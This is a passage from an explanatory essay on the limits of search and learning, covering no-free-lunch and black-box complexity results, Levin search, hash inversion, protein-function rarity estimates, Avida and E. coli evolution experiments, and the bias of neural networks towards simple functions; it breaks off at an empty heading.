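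In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) find a related gap in explanations of why neural networks can fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. Learning theory supports one form of Occam's razor. If a learner chooses from a simple enough family of functions, its error on the training examples is probably close to its error on new ones. Recent explanations instead rely on the simplicity of the individual function that training finds. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity to success on new data, so these explanations rest on an unstated assumption that still needs a defence.

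### Following the methods with the best record

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz takes a different approach, called meta-induction. He accepts that no method can succeed in every possible world, and looks for one that does nearly as well as any available method. Such a method gives more weight to the available methods with better records. Schurz argues that ordinary induction has had the better record so far, so we are justified in continuing to rely on it.

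The combined predictor described earlier shows how this can work without assuming that the world is simple or computable. Suppose we have 1,024 methods and give each a starting weight of 1/1,024. On any sequence, the combination loses at most log2(1,024) = 10 bits more than the best single method. Over 10,000 predictions, that is at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-Induction* (2023), Wolpert accepts that guarantees like Schurz's are genuine, but replies that they do not conflict with his theorems. His theorems compare the average errors of methods taken one at a time, while Schurz's guarantee concerns how the errors of different methods are related on the same data. If all sequences are equally likely, a method's record gives no information about how accurate its next prediction will be. No predictor, including the combination,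 can then average a loss of less than one bit per outcome, although the combination never falls more than ten bits behind the best of its 1,024 methods.

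## Finding the time limits that remain when a problem has structure

A problem can have a short description and still take a very long time to solve. The hidden string with pass/fail scoring is the simplest case, and Everitt and colleagues used it to show that no search method has a low average number of evaluations under a prior that favours simple functions. They warn against making too much of such limits. For a method whose program is 100 bits long, one of their theorems gives a lower bound of only about 2^(−100) × N evaluations on average in a space of N candidates. With 60-bit candidates, that is less than one evaluation, so the bound rules nothing out. Other theorems give limits that matter at practical sizes.

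### Small changes that defeat a fast method

Stefan Droste, Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener proved an "almost no free lunch" theorem in *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics* (2001). They showed that for any function a black-box method solves quickly, one can construct many related functions on which the same method fails. Jansen gives the exact statement in *Assessment of Randomised Search Heuristics*. Suppose a function gives each string of n bits one of N scores, from 0 to N − 1. If we allow one extra score, N, there are at least N^(2^(n/3) − 1) functions on which the method has at most a 2^(−n/3) chance of finding a best string within 2^(n/3) evaluations.

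For n = 60, the budget is 2^20, or 1,048,576 evaluations. We divide the 2^60 strings into 2^40 blocks according to their first 40 bits, so each block contains 2^20 strings. When the method runs on f, its budget lets it visit at most 2^20 blocks, so at least one block has no more than a 2^20/2^40 chance of a visit, or about one in a million. We leave f unchanged outside this block, give one string inside it the new top score, and give the others in the block any lower scores we like. Until the method enters the block, it receives the same scores as it would from f, so its chance of finding the new best string is still at most about one in a million.

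Under the matching-positions score, a hill climber finds a hidden 60-bit string within 61 evaluations. There are 61 possible scores, so by the theorem the hill climber fails on at least 61^1,048,575 functions, a number with about 1.9 million digits. Most of these functions contain a long table of arbitrary scores, but some are hardly more complex than the original. For example, we can raise a single string's score to 61, which adds about 60 bits to the description to identify the string. If the hill climber has a fixed starting point and a fixed order of flips, it fails for all but about one in a trillion choices of this string.

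The theorem doesn't show that such functions occur in practice. The hill climber still finds the string with 60 matches, so the failure may not matter. If the pass test requires a score of 60, the altered function is as easy as the original.

### The fewest evaluations any method needs

The bad functions in the almost-no-free-lunch theorem depend on the method, so a different method might solve them easily. A limit that holds for all methods is black-box complexity, which is the average number of evaluations that the best method needs on its worst problem in a set.

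Black-box complexity is useful only for sets of functions. A single function always has a complexity of one, because some method submits the right answer immediately. Doerr extends this argument to any finite set F of functions. A method can list one best candidate for each function and try them in random order, which takes at most (|F| + 1)/2 evaluations on average. If a problem is one of a thousand known functions, this method needs at most 500.5 evaluations on average, however large the search space is.

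For a hidden 60-bit string, the limit depends heavily on the feedback.

| Feedback on each string | Evaluations the best method needs |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | about 5.8 × 10^17 |
| Number of correct bits before the first wrong one | about 30 |
| Number of matching positions | at least 10 |
| Matches worth 1, 2, 4 and so on, in an unknown order of positions | at most 8 |

The limit of 10 comes from dividing the 60 bits needed to identify the string by the most information one score can provide. A matching-positions score has 61 possible values, so it provides at most log2 61, or about 5.9 bits. The hill climber discards most of this information because it uses each score only to decide whether to keep one flip. In the 1960s, Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied an equivalent puzzle about weighing coins. They showed that scoring a number of random strings proportional to n/log n, all chosen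 in advance, very probably reveals the target.

A method can also be slow on a problem that is easy for other methods. Doerr describes "jump" functions, which hide the score near the target. Suppose a string's score is the number of its 60 bits that match the target if that number is between 5 and 55, and every other string except the target scores 0. A simple evolutionary algorithm keeps one string and flips each of its bits with probability 1/60. It climbs to 55 matches and then has to flip exactly the five wrong bits at once, which takes about two billion attempts on average. But a method designed for this feedback can start from a random string near the middle of the range and score each of its 60 one-bit neighbours. Each rise or fall reveals one bit of the target, so the method can submit the target as its 62nd evaluation.

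### Why few evaluations can still take a long time

Black-box complexity leaves out any computing between evaluations, which is why finding the largest group of linked nodes in a graph needs so few evaluations. Jansen gives another example, using functions that add up terms involving at most two bits each. For 60 bits, a method can evaluate the 1,831 strings that contain at most two ones and calculate the weight of every term by subtraction. It can then work out the best string from these weights and evaluate it, for a total of 1,832 evaluations. But working out the best string is NP-hard, so it may take exponential time.

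NP is the class of yes/no questions for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes/no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without being given a proof. The hardest questions in NP are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every question in NP. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as these. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

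Culberson argues that the conjecture that P ≠ NP restricts search much more severely than the no-free-lunch theorems do. Those theorems cover enormous sets of functions about which the searcher knows almost nothing. But if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can colour every graph with the fewest possible colours, even when it is given the whole graph. Culberson reports that, under the same assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a number of colours within a constant factor of the minimum.

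The conjecture concerns the worst cases, though. Culberson notes that many NP-complete problems have large families of instances that simple algorithms solve easily. So proving that a task is NP-hard doesn't show that the instance someone needs to solve will take long.

### Levin's universal search

A searcher who can check answers quickly doesn't have to design a solver. In the early 1970s, the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a method that searches all possible programs for one. As Hutter explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, the method runs all programs side by side and gives a program of ℓ bits a 2^(−ℓ) share of the computing time.

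Schmidhuber, in *The New AI*, describes a version that works in rounds:

1. Set a time limit of T steps for the round.
2. Run each program of ℓ bits for up to 2^(−ℓ) × T steps, including the time needed to check its answer.
3. If no answer passes, double T and start again.

No program is the beginning of another, so their shares add up to at most 1 and a round takes at most T steps. A solver of ℓ bits that needs t steps will finish once T reaches 2^ℓ × t. Because T doubles each round, the final T is less than twice this amount, and all the rounds together take less than twice the final T. The whole search therefore takes fewer than 4 × 2^ℓ × t steps.

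The table gives 2^ℓ × t for a machine that carries out a billion steps per second.

| Length of the solver | If the solver takes 1,000 steps | If the solver takes a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second | 12 days |
| 60 bits | 36,500 years | 37 billion years |

A million machines working in parallel would reduce 36,500 years to about 13 days, but that gain would disappear if the solver were 20 bits longer. These programs are also very short, since 60 bits is less than eight characters of text at eight bits per character.

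The factor 2^ℓ does not grow with the size of the problem, so *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes the search as matching the fastest algorithm's speed except for this factor. If a polynomial-time solver for an NP-complete problem exists, Levin search therefore already finds solutions in polynomial time whenever they exist. But for a 1,000-bit solver the factor is about 10^301, so the guarantee has no practical value. Hutter's alternative avoids the factor by also searching for proofs about how fast programs run. Schmidhuber objects that this proof search adds a constant delay, which may also be huge.

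Levin search can find a longer solver before a shorter one if the longer one runs fast enough. A 30-bit solver that takes 2^40 steps needs a time limit of 2^70, while a 50-bit solver that takes 2^10 steps needs only 2^60, so the search finds the longer program about a thousand times sooner. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, similarly defines the difficulty of an individual problem as the smallest value of ℓ + log2 t among the programs that solve it. With this definition, we can ask how hard it is to find a proof of one particular theorem.

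Levin doubts that the constant factor has to be enormous. Human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove difficult theorems, so he suspects that we have an efficient and fairly universal way of guessing. He calls this "just a feeling", and whether such a method exists is still an open question. It would need a language that wastes very few bits, because each unnecessary bit in a program doubles the search time. Mathematicians also start with centuries of earlier results, and their success could owe as much to these as to any built-in language.

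### How stored subprograms shorten the search

Ray Solomonoff called t/P the "conceptual jump size", where t is a solver's running time and P is the probability that the searcher assigns to the solver's program. If P is 2^(−ℓ), this equals the earlier 2^ℓ × t. But a searcher can assign higher probabilities to pieces of program that have worked on previous problems, which makes the next jump smaller.

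Suppose a 60-bit solver consists of three 20-bit subprograms, each of which also solves an easier problem with its own test. Levin search can find them one at a time, in about 3 × 2^20 running times. It then stores them in a library of 16 subprograms and refers to each with a four-bit code. The complete solver is now 12 bits long (ignoring the few bits needed to mark these as library codes), so finding it takes another 2^12 running times. If every program takes 1,000 steps, the search lasts about three seconds instead of 36,500 years.

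Most of this saving comes from the separate tests. If only the complete solver could be tested, the searcher couldn't tell which 20-bit pieces were worth storing. The library also has to be small or well organised. With a million equally likely entries, each code would take about 20 bits, and nothing would be saved. But a useless library need not slow the search much. If the searcher gives it half the total probability, solvers that don't use it take only twice as long to find.

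*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) applies the same idea to AI systems. It treats the purpose of learning as solving new tasks faster, and relates the maximum speed-up to the information the training data share with the new task. In Levin search, each bit of the solver already known from earlier experience halves the search time, so ten bits make the search 1,024 times faster.

### Finding an input with a given hash

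For some problems, nobody knows how to test part of an answer. Cryptographers design hash functions so that finding an input that produces a given hash is one of these problems. A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. Changing one bit of the input changes about half of the output bits with no apparent pattern, so counting how many output bits match the hash we want doesn't show whether our guess is close to the right input.

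Suppose someone chooses a random 60-bit string and publishes its SHA-256 hash. A short program fully describes the problem of recovering the string, and a computer can check a guess almost instantly. Still, nobody has published a method much faster than trying the strings one by one, which takes about 5.8 × 10^17 attempts on average, or 18 years at a billion attempts per second. If we know nothing about the input and want any string with a given 256-bit hash, guessing takes about 10^77 attempts.

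Levin search would find a short, fast program for reversing the hash if there were one. Otherwise, it eventually reaches a program that prints the right string, but reaching it takes at least as long as guessing.

The black-box limit for pass/fail scoring doesn't prove that the hash problem is hard, because the searcher can read the hash function's code. *Aligning a toy model of optimization*, a forum post about AI safety, imagines a device that finds the best n-bit input using about n times the computation of one evaluation. With such a device, recovering the 60-bit string would take about as much computation as 60 hashes. A commenter on the post explains that cryptographers generally can't prove that no algorithm will break a cipher, so they rely on many capable people having tried and failed. Some ciphers have a proof that breaking them would also solve a problem such as factoring large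 numbers, but the belief that factoring is hard also rests on failed attempts.

### What a quantum computer could gain

Lov Grover's quantum search algorithm finds one target among N candidates with about 0.79 × √N evaluations. For a 60-bit string this is about 840 million, compared with 5.8 × 10^17 for blind search. Doubling the hidden string to 120 bits more than cancels this gain. For a 256-bit hash, the algorithm would still need about 2.7 × 10^38 evaluations, or around 10^22 years at a billion per second.

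With pass/fail feedback, no quantum method can improve on this square-root saving by more than a constant factor. Quantum computers can save far more on some problems whose structure they can use, such as factoring.

### Which limits have proofs

Levin recounts how people can mistake a limit on some methods for a limit on all of them. In the 1950s, the mathematician Sergey Yablonsky believed he had proved that one problem required nearly exhaustive search. Andrey Kolmogorov objected that the proof covered only a particular type of algorithm. Kolmogorov also presented mathematicians with the common belief that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps as a challenge. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster way, and later improvements brought the time close to n.

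| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| With pass/fail feedback, finding one target among N takes (N + 1)/2 evaluations on average | Proved for non-quantum black-box search |
| With the same feedback, quantum search needs a number of evaluations proportional to √N | Proved |
| Any black-box method fails within 2^(n/3) evaluations on very many functions related to one it solves | Proved |
| No polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-complete problem | Conjecture (P ≠ NP) |
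| No quantum computer solves an NP-complete problem in polynomial time | Conjecture |
| Reversing a good cryptographic hash takes about as long as guessing | Conjecture |

A proof that P ≠ NP would not establish the last claim, because it would show only that every algorithm for an NP-complete problem is slow on some inputs, while a secure hash has to be hard to reverse for almost every input. A proof that P = NP would not necessarily make hashes easy to reverse either, because a polynomial-time algorithm can still be too slow to use.

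## Estimating how common working solutions are and whether steps lead to them

When someone tries to reverse a good hash, very few inputs work, and a near miss scores no better than any other failure. Most searches are easier in at least one of these ways. How far a search gets within its budget depends on the share of candidates that work and on whether partial solutions score well enough for the search to keep them, and biologists have measured both.

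### One jump or three steps

Suppose a device needs three parts, and a random attempt at any one part gets it right one time in 100. If only the complete device passes the test, an attempt has to get all three parts right at once, which happens one time in 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000. If the test also rewards the first part alone, and then the first two together, the search can keep each success while it works on the next part. Each part then takes 100 attempts on average, so the whole device takes about 300 attempts.

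| Partial devices that score | Average attempts | Chance of success within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| The first part | 10,100 | 8.6% |
| The first part, and the first two together | 300 | 99.7% |

In the middle row, the search finds the first part quickly, then spends nearly all of its time trying to find the other two at once, which has a one in 10,000 chance of success. A search can therefore get through many small steps quickly, and how long it takes depends mostly on the widest gap without a reward.

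The calculation assumes that the search can build the rest of the solution on any first part that scores. If some of these parts can't be extended to a full solution, the search can earn its first reward and then get stuck.

### Finding ATP-binding proteins among random sequences

Proteins are chains of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds. To estimate what share of random chains can do something useful, Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, made 6 trillion proteins, each with 80 randomly chosen amino acids. They then looked for any that bind ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. Their sample was a tiny fraction of the about 10^104 possible chains of this length, but because it was random, the share that works in it is a fair estimate of the share among all of them.

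A chemical bond joined each protein to the RNA that encoded it, so the researchers could keep the proteins that stuck to ATP, copy their RNA and make more of them for the next round. Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, reports that 6.2% of the enriched library bound ATP after eight rounds. Binders were far rarer in the original library. The selection yielded four new ATP-binding proteins that seemed unrelated to one another or to any known protein.

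The resulting estimate is that about one random chain in 10^11 binds ATP. Four successes in 6 trillion is only one in 1.5 trillion, so the estimate presumably allows for binders that the selection lost. At the estimated rate, the original library would have held about 60 binders. Finding one by blind search is about as hard as guessing a 37-bit string.

Brem points out that the proteins from the first eight rounds seem to have used their attached RNA to bind ATP, so working proteins may be rarer than the estimate suggests. The binders were also fragile. According to *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein*, one of them, called 18-19, stays folded and dissolved only when ATP is plentiful. Researchers then added increasing amounts of a chemical that unfolds proteins and selected for variants that still bound ATP. Selection can start improving a protein that at first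 works only crudely. Still, Szostak says in *Close to a miracle*, from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, that "getting function from randomness is hard."

Similar experiments give some idea of how much the figure depends on the task and the materials. Wilson, Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *The use of mRNA display to select high-affinity protein-binding peptides*, found 20 different peptides (short protein chains) that bind the protein streptavidin in a library of about 10^13, or at least one in 500 billion. *Comparison of the Frequency of Functional SH3 Domains* describes two libraries of variants of the same small binding module, built from different sets of amino acids. Working versions became more common in one library after three rounds of selection, but not in the other after five.

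Researchers have also selected for catalysis, which is usually more demanding than binding. *Selection and evolution of enzymes* reports new enzymes that join pieces of RNA. These came from a library built on an existing protein structure, so we can't use their frequency to estimate how common enzymes are among completely random chains.

### A much lower estimate for one enzyme

In 2004, Douglas Axe estimated how many amino acid sequences would form a working part of beta-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin and similar antibiotics. He started with a version that worked weakly and replaced clusters of ten amino acids at random, keeping the pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling positions typical of proteins that fold into the same shape. He then tested which versions still worked at a low level.

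From four such experiments, Axe estimated that about one in 10^64 of the sequences with the right pattern would work. After allowing for how common suitable patterns are and how many folds might do a given job, he estimated that perhaps one in 10^77 sequences would perform a specified function using any fold of that size. For another enzyme, chorismate mutase, mutation experiments suggest that about one in 10^23 sequences would work.

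| What counts as working | Basis of the estimate | Share that works | Hidden string of equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding ATP in any way | Random library | 1 in 10^11 | 37 bits |
| Binding streptavidin in any way | Random library | at least 1 in 5 × 10^11 | 39 bits |
| Same structure and function as chorismate mutase | Mutations | 1 in 10^23 | 76 bits |
| Forming a working beta-lactamase domain, given the right pattern | Mutations | 1 in 10^64 | 213 bits |
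| A specified function, using any fold of that size | Mutations and further assumptions | 1 in 10^77 | 256 bits |

The estimates in the first and last rows differ by a factor of 10^66, but they don't contradict each other because they use different criteria. Keefe and Szostak counted every chain that did a simple job, whatever its shape. Axe required a larger structure that could support an enzyme's active site, so a protein could easily meet Keefe and Szostak's criterion and fail his. Most of his experimental evidence concerns one fold.

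The methods also differ. The ATP binders were found directly in a lab experiment, but no one could make a library large enough to find a one-in-10^64 sequence by chance, so Axe had to multiply the results for small regions to estimate the figure for the whole domain. Suppose, in round numbers, that a domain has 15 clusters and one in 20,000 random versions of each cluster works. The product is about one in 3 × 10^64. If the true share for each cluster were one in 2,000, the product would be about one in 3 × 10^49, so an error of a factor of ten in each cluster becomes an error of a factor of 10^15 in the total.

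Supporters and critics of intelligent design have argued over what Axe's figure covers. In the forum discussion *Folds vs. Functions*, a critic accuses Ann Gauger, who defends Axe's conclusions, of switching between the rarity of folds and the rarity of functions. A defender in another thread, *Gauger and Mercer*, replies that Axe estimated how many sequences adopt a particular working fold, then generalised using two similar studies. These informal exchanges carry much less weight than an experiment, but the distinction matters because a function may be common even if each fold that can perform it is rare.

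The critic also quotes Gauger's claim that protein diversity can't be explained without design unless working sequences are very common or close enough together for evolution to move between them. Axe's figure concerns the first condition. Even if it is right, a protein that already works could still be a few mutations away from one that does something new.

### Simple forms turn up more often

Counting sequences is also different from counting the forms they produce. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, simulated genomes that encode square tiles, which stick together to make shapes. All 13,079,255 shapes made of 16 tiles had the same top fitness. The 17 with the most rotational symmetry accounted for about 30% of the evolutionary outcomes, roughly 230,000 times their share of the shapes.

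A symmetrical shape can reuse the same kind of bond, so the genome has to specify less. The rest of the genome can vary without changing the shape, so more genomes produce it. Solomonoff's prior favours simple outputs for much the same reason. Johnston and colleagues also sampled 100 million genomes at random, without selection, and the frequencies of the 16-tile shapes closely matched those from the evolutionary runs, so the preference for symmetry came from the way genomes turn into shapes.

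RNA molecules of 30 letters can fold into about 3 million patterns of bonds, but a database of natural RNAs contained only 17,603 of these. Patterns that came up more often when random sequences were folded on a computer also tended to appear more often in the database, with a correlation of 0.71.

The share of forms that work can therefore be a poor guide to a search's hit rate. Blind search over genomes finds a simple working form much sooner than you would expect from a count of forms, and a complex one much later. Keefe and Szostak's figure already includes any such effect, because they sampled sequences. It is less clear how far the bias extends to whole bodies. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* finds it in Richard Dawkins's biomorphs, a simple computer model of how bodies develop, but warns that clear evidence from real development will be harder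 to get.

### Rewarding the steps in digital organisms

A direct way to test whether steps matter is to remove their rewards and run the search again. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues did this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) with Avida, a program in which small pieces of code copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for computing time. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 let it copy itself and the other 35 did nothing.

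An organism ran faster if it could perform any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The only logic instruction available was "nand", and a program for EQU has to use it at least five times, combined with other instructions. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions. The reward doubled with each extra nand a function needs, from a factor of 2 for the simplest functions to 32 for EQU. If any of the 32 output bits was wrong, the organism got no reward for that function.

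| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 |
| All except one or two of the simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row tested an average of 21.5 million different genomes each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned rewards, so a lack of attempts does not explain their failure. If each genome had the same chance of success in both cases, about 33 of the 50 populations would have evolved EQU. None did, which suggests that each population's chance was below about 6%.

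No particular simple function was essential for EQU to evolve. It evolved in at least one population under each of the 36 schemes that left out one or two rewards. This means EQU could evolve in many ways, and removing one or two rewards made little difference.

The researchers could also trace every ancestor. In one population, EQU appeared at the 111th genetic change along the lineage that prevailed. It depended on 35 instructions, 22 of which also served simpler functions. A single mutation completed EQU, but only because the other pieces were already there for other purposes.

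Of those 111 changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The change just before EQU appeared destroyed the simple NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed this change in the first organism that performed EQU, it could no longer perform EQU. A hill climber that rejected every harmful change would not have followed this route.

Lenski and colleagues expected critics to say they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function, EQU, that could build on useful simpler ones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires just that, and that EQU never evolved when the simpler functions were not rewarded. This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that mutation and selection cannot build complex functions at all. The rewards contained no program for EQU, although the researchers did choose functions that share components. Experiments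 in Avida can't show whether similar steps lead to a given function in nature.

### Replaying the citrate experiment

In the long-term *E. coli* experiment, one population evolved the ability to grow on citrate after about 31,500 generations. This might have required an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or a more ordinary mutation that worked only after earlier ones had occurred. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* by restarting evolution with bacteria saved from different points in the population's history. If the first explanation were right, early and late samples would be equally likely to evolve the ability again.

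Researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 early samples. Later samples were more likely to produce them, which suggests that a helpful mutation had arisen by generation 20,000. *Historical contingency in the evolution of E. coli* (The Panda's Thumb, 2008) emphasises that the ability did not require a lucky set of mutations to appear at once.

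We can calculate from the ancestor's result that its success rate under those conditions was probably below one in 2.8 trillion cells. But the conditions matter, since results came much faster when citrate was the only food.

Blount (2012) divides the process into three stages. In the first, earlier mutations made the ability easier to evolve. In the second, a duplication of a stretch of DNA put a copy of a citrate transporter gene next to a genetic switch that is active in oxygen, which gave the cells a weak ability to use citrate. In the third, further mutations improved this ability. One of them increased the supply of another transporter, which brings back the substances that the cell must export in exchange for citrate. By generation 33,000, cells that could use all of the citrate had taken over.

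Leon and colleagues tested the middle step by adding the switched-on transporter gene to bacteria from different times. In the strain that evolved the ability, the gene raised fitness by about 2%. In the original ancestor it seemed to raise fitness by 1%, although this was close to the smallest difference the test could detect. So the step was probably slightly beneficial from the start, but cells with more useful mutations would have outcompeted the cells that had it.

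Some of those other mutations removed the first step's benefit. The added gene lowered fitness in 11 of the 23 intermediate strains that the researchers tested, and in five of them by more than 20%. They conclude that the ability could spread only after further mutations had restored the step's benefit and competition from other beneficial mutations had slowed. The first step's small benefit was not enough here because mutations with larger benefits took the population in other directions.

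### How long evolution waits when no step is rewarded

In *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues calculated how the waiting time for a working gene grows with the gene's length. In their main model, a gene works if at most a certain fraction of its letters differ from an ideal sequence. All other sequences are equally fit, so the gene changes at random until it reaches one that works.

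DNA has four letters, so a random change to a wrong letter corrects it only one time in three, while any change to a correct letter spoils it. Suppose a gene has 1,000 letters and works if at most 100 are wrong. With 101 wrong letters, it is one mutation away from working. But the next mutation has a 3.4% chance of correcting a letter and an 89.9% chance of spoiling one, which is about 27 times as likely. Random mutations therefore tend to increase the number of wrong letters until it reaches about 750, where the two chances are equal.

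Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the average time to reach a target gene grows exponentially with the gene's length if the target allows fewer than three-quarters of the letters to be wrong. This holds even for a gene that starts only a few mutations away. They estimate that a bacterium dividing every 20 minutes would have had only about 10^14 generations in 3.5 billion years, which is probably too few. Many independent populations that start far from the target do not solve the problem either, unless their number also grows exponentially.

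They propose getting around this by repeatedly restarting the search from nearby. When a working gene is accidentally duplicated, the spare copy can change without harming the original, and the same duplication can happen repeatedly. In the example above, a copy that starts three mutations from the target has about one chance in 18,000 of reaching it before drifting away. A steady supply of copies would therefore produce one success per 18,000 or so on average, even with no reward for the steps in between.

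The exponential result depends on the flat region around the target, so it doesn't apply when rewards lead all the way to the target, as they did in Avida. Whether a search succeeds also depends on how common working sequences are. Chatterjee and colleagues accept that a large random pool may contain working sequences if they are common enough, as ATP binders were, but they don't think relying on such pools can be a general solution for long sequences.

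They suggest testing their account in the laboratory by disabling a known protein with a few mutations, then letting many copies evolve from there. Any one copy should usually fail to recover the function, but repeated attempts should recover it in a reasonable time. The experiment could also show whether some copies reach a different sequence that does the same job.

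## Judging what gradient training can find

Neural network training calculates which small changes would reduce the error before making them, whereas natural selection can only test a change after a mutation has made it. The loss measures how wrong a network's outputs are on the training examples, and the gradient shows how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats.

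Gradient training takes far less computation than black-box search. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained one network with 1,649,402 parameters to classify photographs. A black-box search would need 1,649,403 evaluations to estimate the gradient by changing one parameter at a time. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, computes the whole gradient with only a few times the computation of one evaluation.

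However, a gradient describes how the loss changes only near the current parameter values. Following it may not lead to a low loss, and a low loss on the training examples doesn't guarantee correct answers on new inputs.

### How often each function turns up

Many different parameter settings make a network compute the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured how unevenly the settings are distributed among functions. Their network had seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output, which gives 2^7 = 128 input combinations and 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions. They chose the parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared.

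The results fit a formula in which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r). The most common function would turn up about 1.1% of the time, and the millionth most common about once in 89 million tries. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^−39. Only the most common functions could appear in the sample, so the estimate that probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude is an extrapolation.

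The common functions were simple. A network always outputs "yes" if the constant added to its final output is large enough, and most of its other parameters can then take almost any value. A function with no pattern needs many parameters to be right at once. Symmetrical tile shapes were common among random genomes for the same reason.

Valle Pérez and colleagues relate this to an upper limit on the probability of a function f,

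P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b),

where K is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The limit does not prove that a network is biased, but if some functions are much more common than others, they must be simple.

### Weakening the bias towards simplicity

A bias towards simple functions could accompany good predictions without causing them. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* reports an experiment that tested this by varying the strength of the bias. The researchers again used functions of seven yes/no inputs, but with a type of network whose bias weakens when the random starting parameters are more spread out. They trained each network on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations until it got all of them right, then tested it on the other 64.

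About 1.8 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 training examples. A learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the test. Networks with a strong bias did well on simple targets, while those with a weaker bias did significantly worse. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. This was still not enough, because there are so many more complex functions than simple ones. Suppose the target has a complexity of 30 bits, and functions with no pattern have about 128 bits. Nearly all of the 2^128 functions have no pattern, and about 2^64 of those fit the training examples by luck.

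| How a function's weight depends on its complexity | Weight of the target | Combined weight of the patternless functions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Halves with every extra bit | 2^−30 | 2^−64 |
| Halves with every two extra bits | 2^−15 | 1 |
| Stays the same | 1 | 2^64 |

In the first row, the target is 17 billion times as likely as all the patternless functions combined. In the second row, the target is about 560 trillion times as likely as any single patternless function, but all of them combined are 32,768 times as likely as the target. The strongly biased networks had a weighting close to the first row's, which is also roughly the weighting in Solomonoff's prior.

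The researchers could predict fairly well which functions training would find by multiplying how often functions of each complexity appeared before training by the chance that such functions would fit the training examples. For instance, a function that is wrong on 10% of inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of getting 64 random examples right. In this small system, gradient training finds roughly the same functions as choosing random parameters until some fit, and mainly speeds up the search.

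Networks with a weaker bias also made more errors on new images when the task was to classify handwritten digits or small photographs. But the researchers distinguish between explaining why large networks can generalise at all and explaining why some generalise better than others. They expect biases that arise during training, which their experiment doesn't measure, to matter a great deal for systems such as GPT-4.

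Because of the no-free-lunch theorem for learning, the strong bias helps only if the targets that people care about tend to be simple.

### Fitting random labels

Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can also fit data with no pattern. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, replaced every training image's label with a random one, and left the training settings unchanged.

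| Labels on the training images | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

Training on random labels took only a few times as long as training on the true ones. A larger network also reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million images with random labels from 1,000 classes.

This result shows that gradient training can find settings that reproduce an arbitrary list of answers. The network memorised the list but didn't generalise, since its 9.78% accuracy on new images is about what guessing among ten classes would give. It therefore gained new functionality if the test is to reproduce the training labels, but not if the test is to classify new images.

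It is also unsurprising that such settings exist. Zhang and colleagues proved that a simple network with 2n + d parameters can give any labels to n examples of d numbers each. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, that is about 103,000 parameters, far fewer than their network had.

Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a network could not have fitted the random labels if training could reach only a small family of functions. The result therefore also rules out such a limit as the explanation of why networks do well on real data, even though a limit like that would probably make good performance on the training images carry over to new ones. The bias towards simplicity must instead be a preference that training can override when no simple function fits.

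A network trained on random labels can still learn something about the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), researchers trained networks on random labels and then trained them further on new images. The first stage sometimes helped the second, but under other conditions it hurt because the later layers had become too specialised.

### Measuring the pattern in real labels

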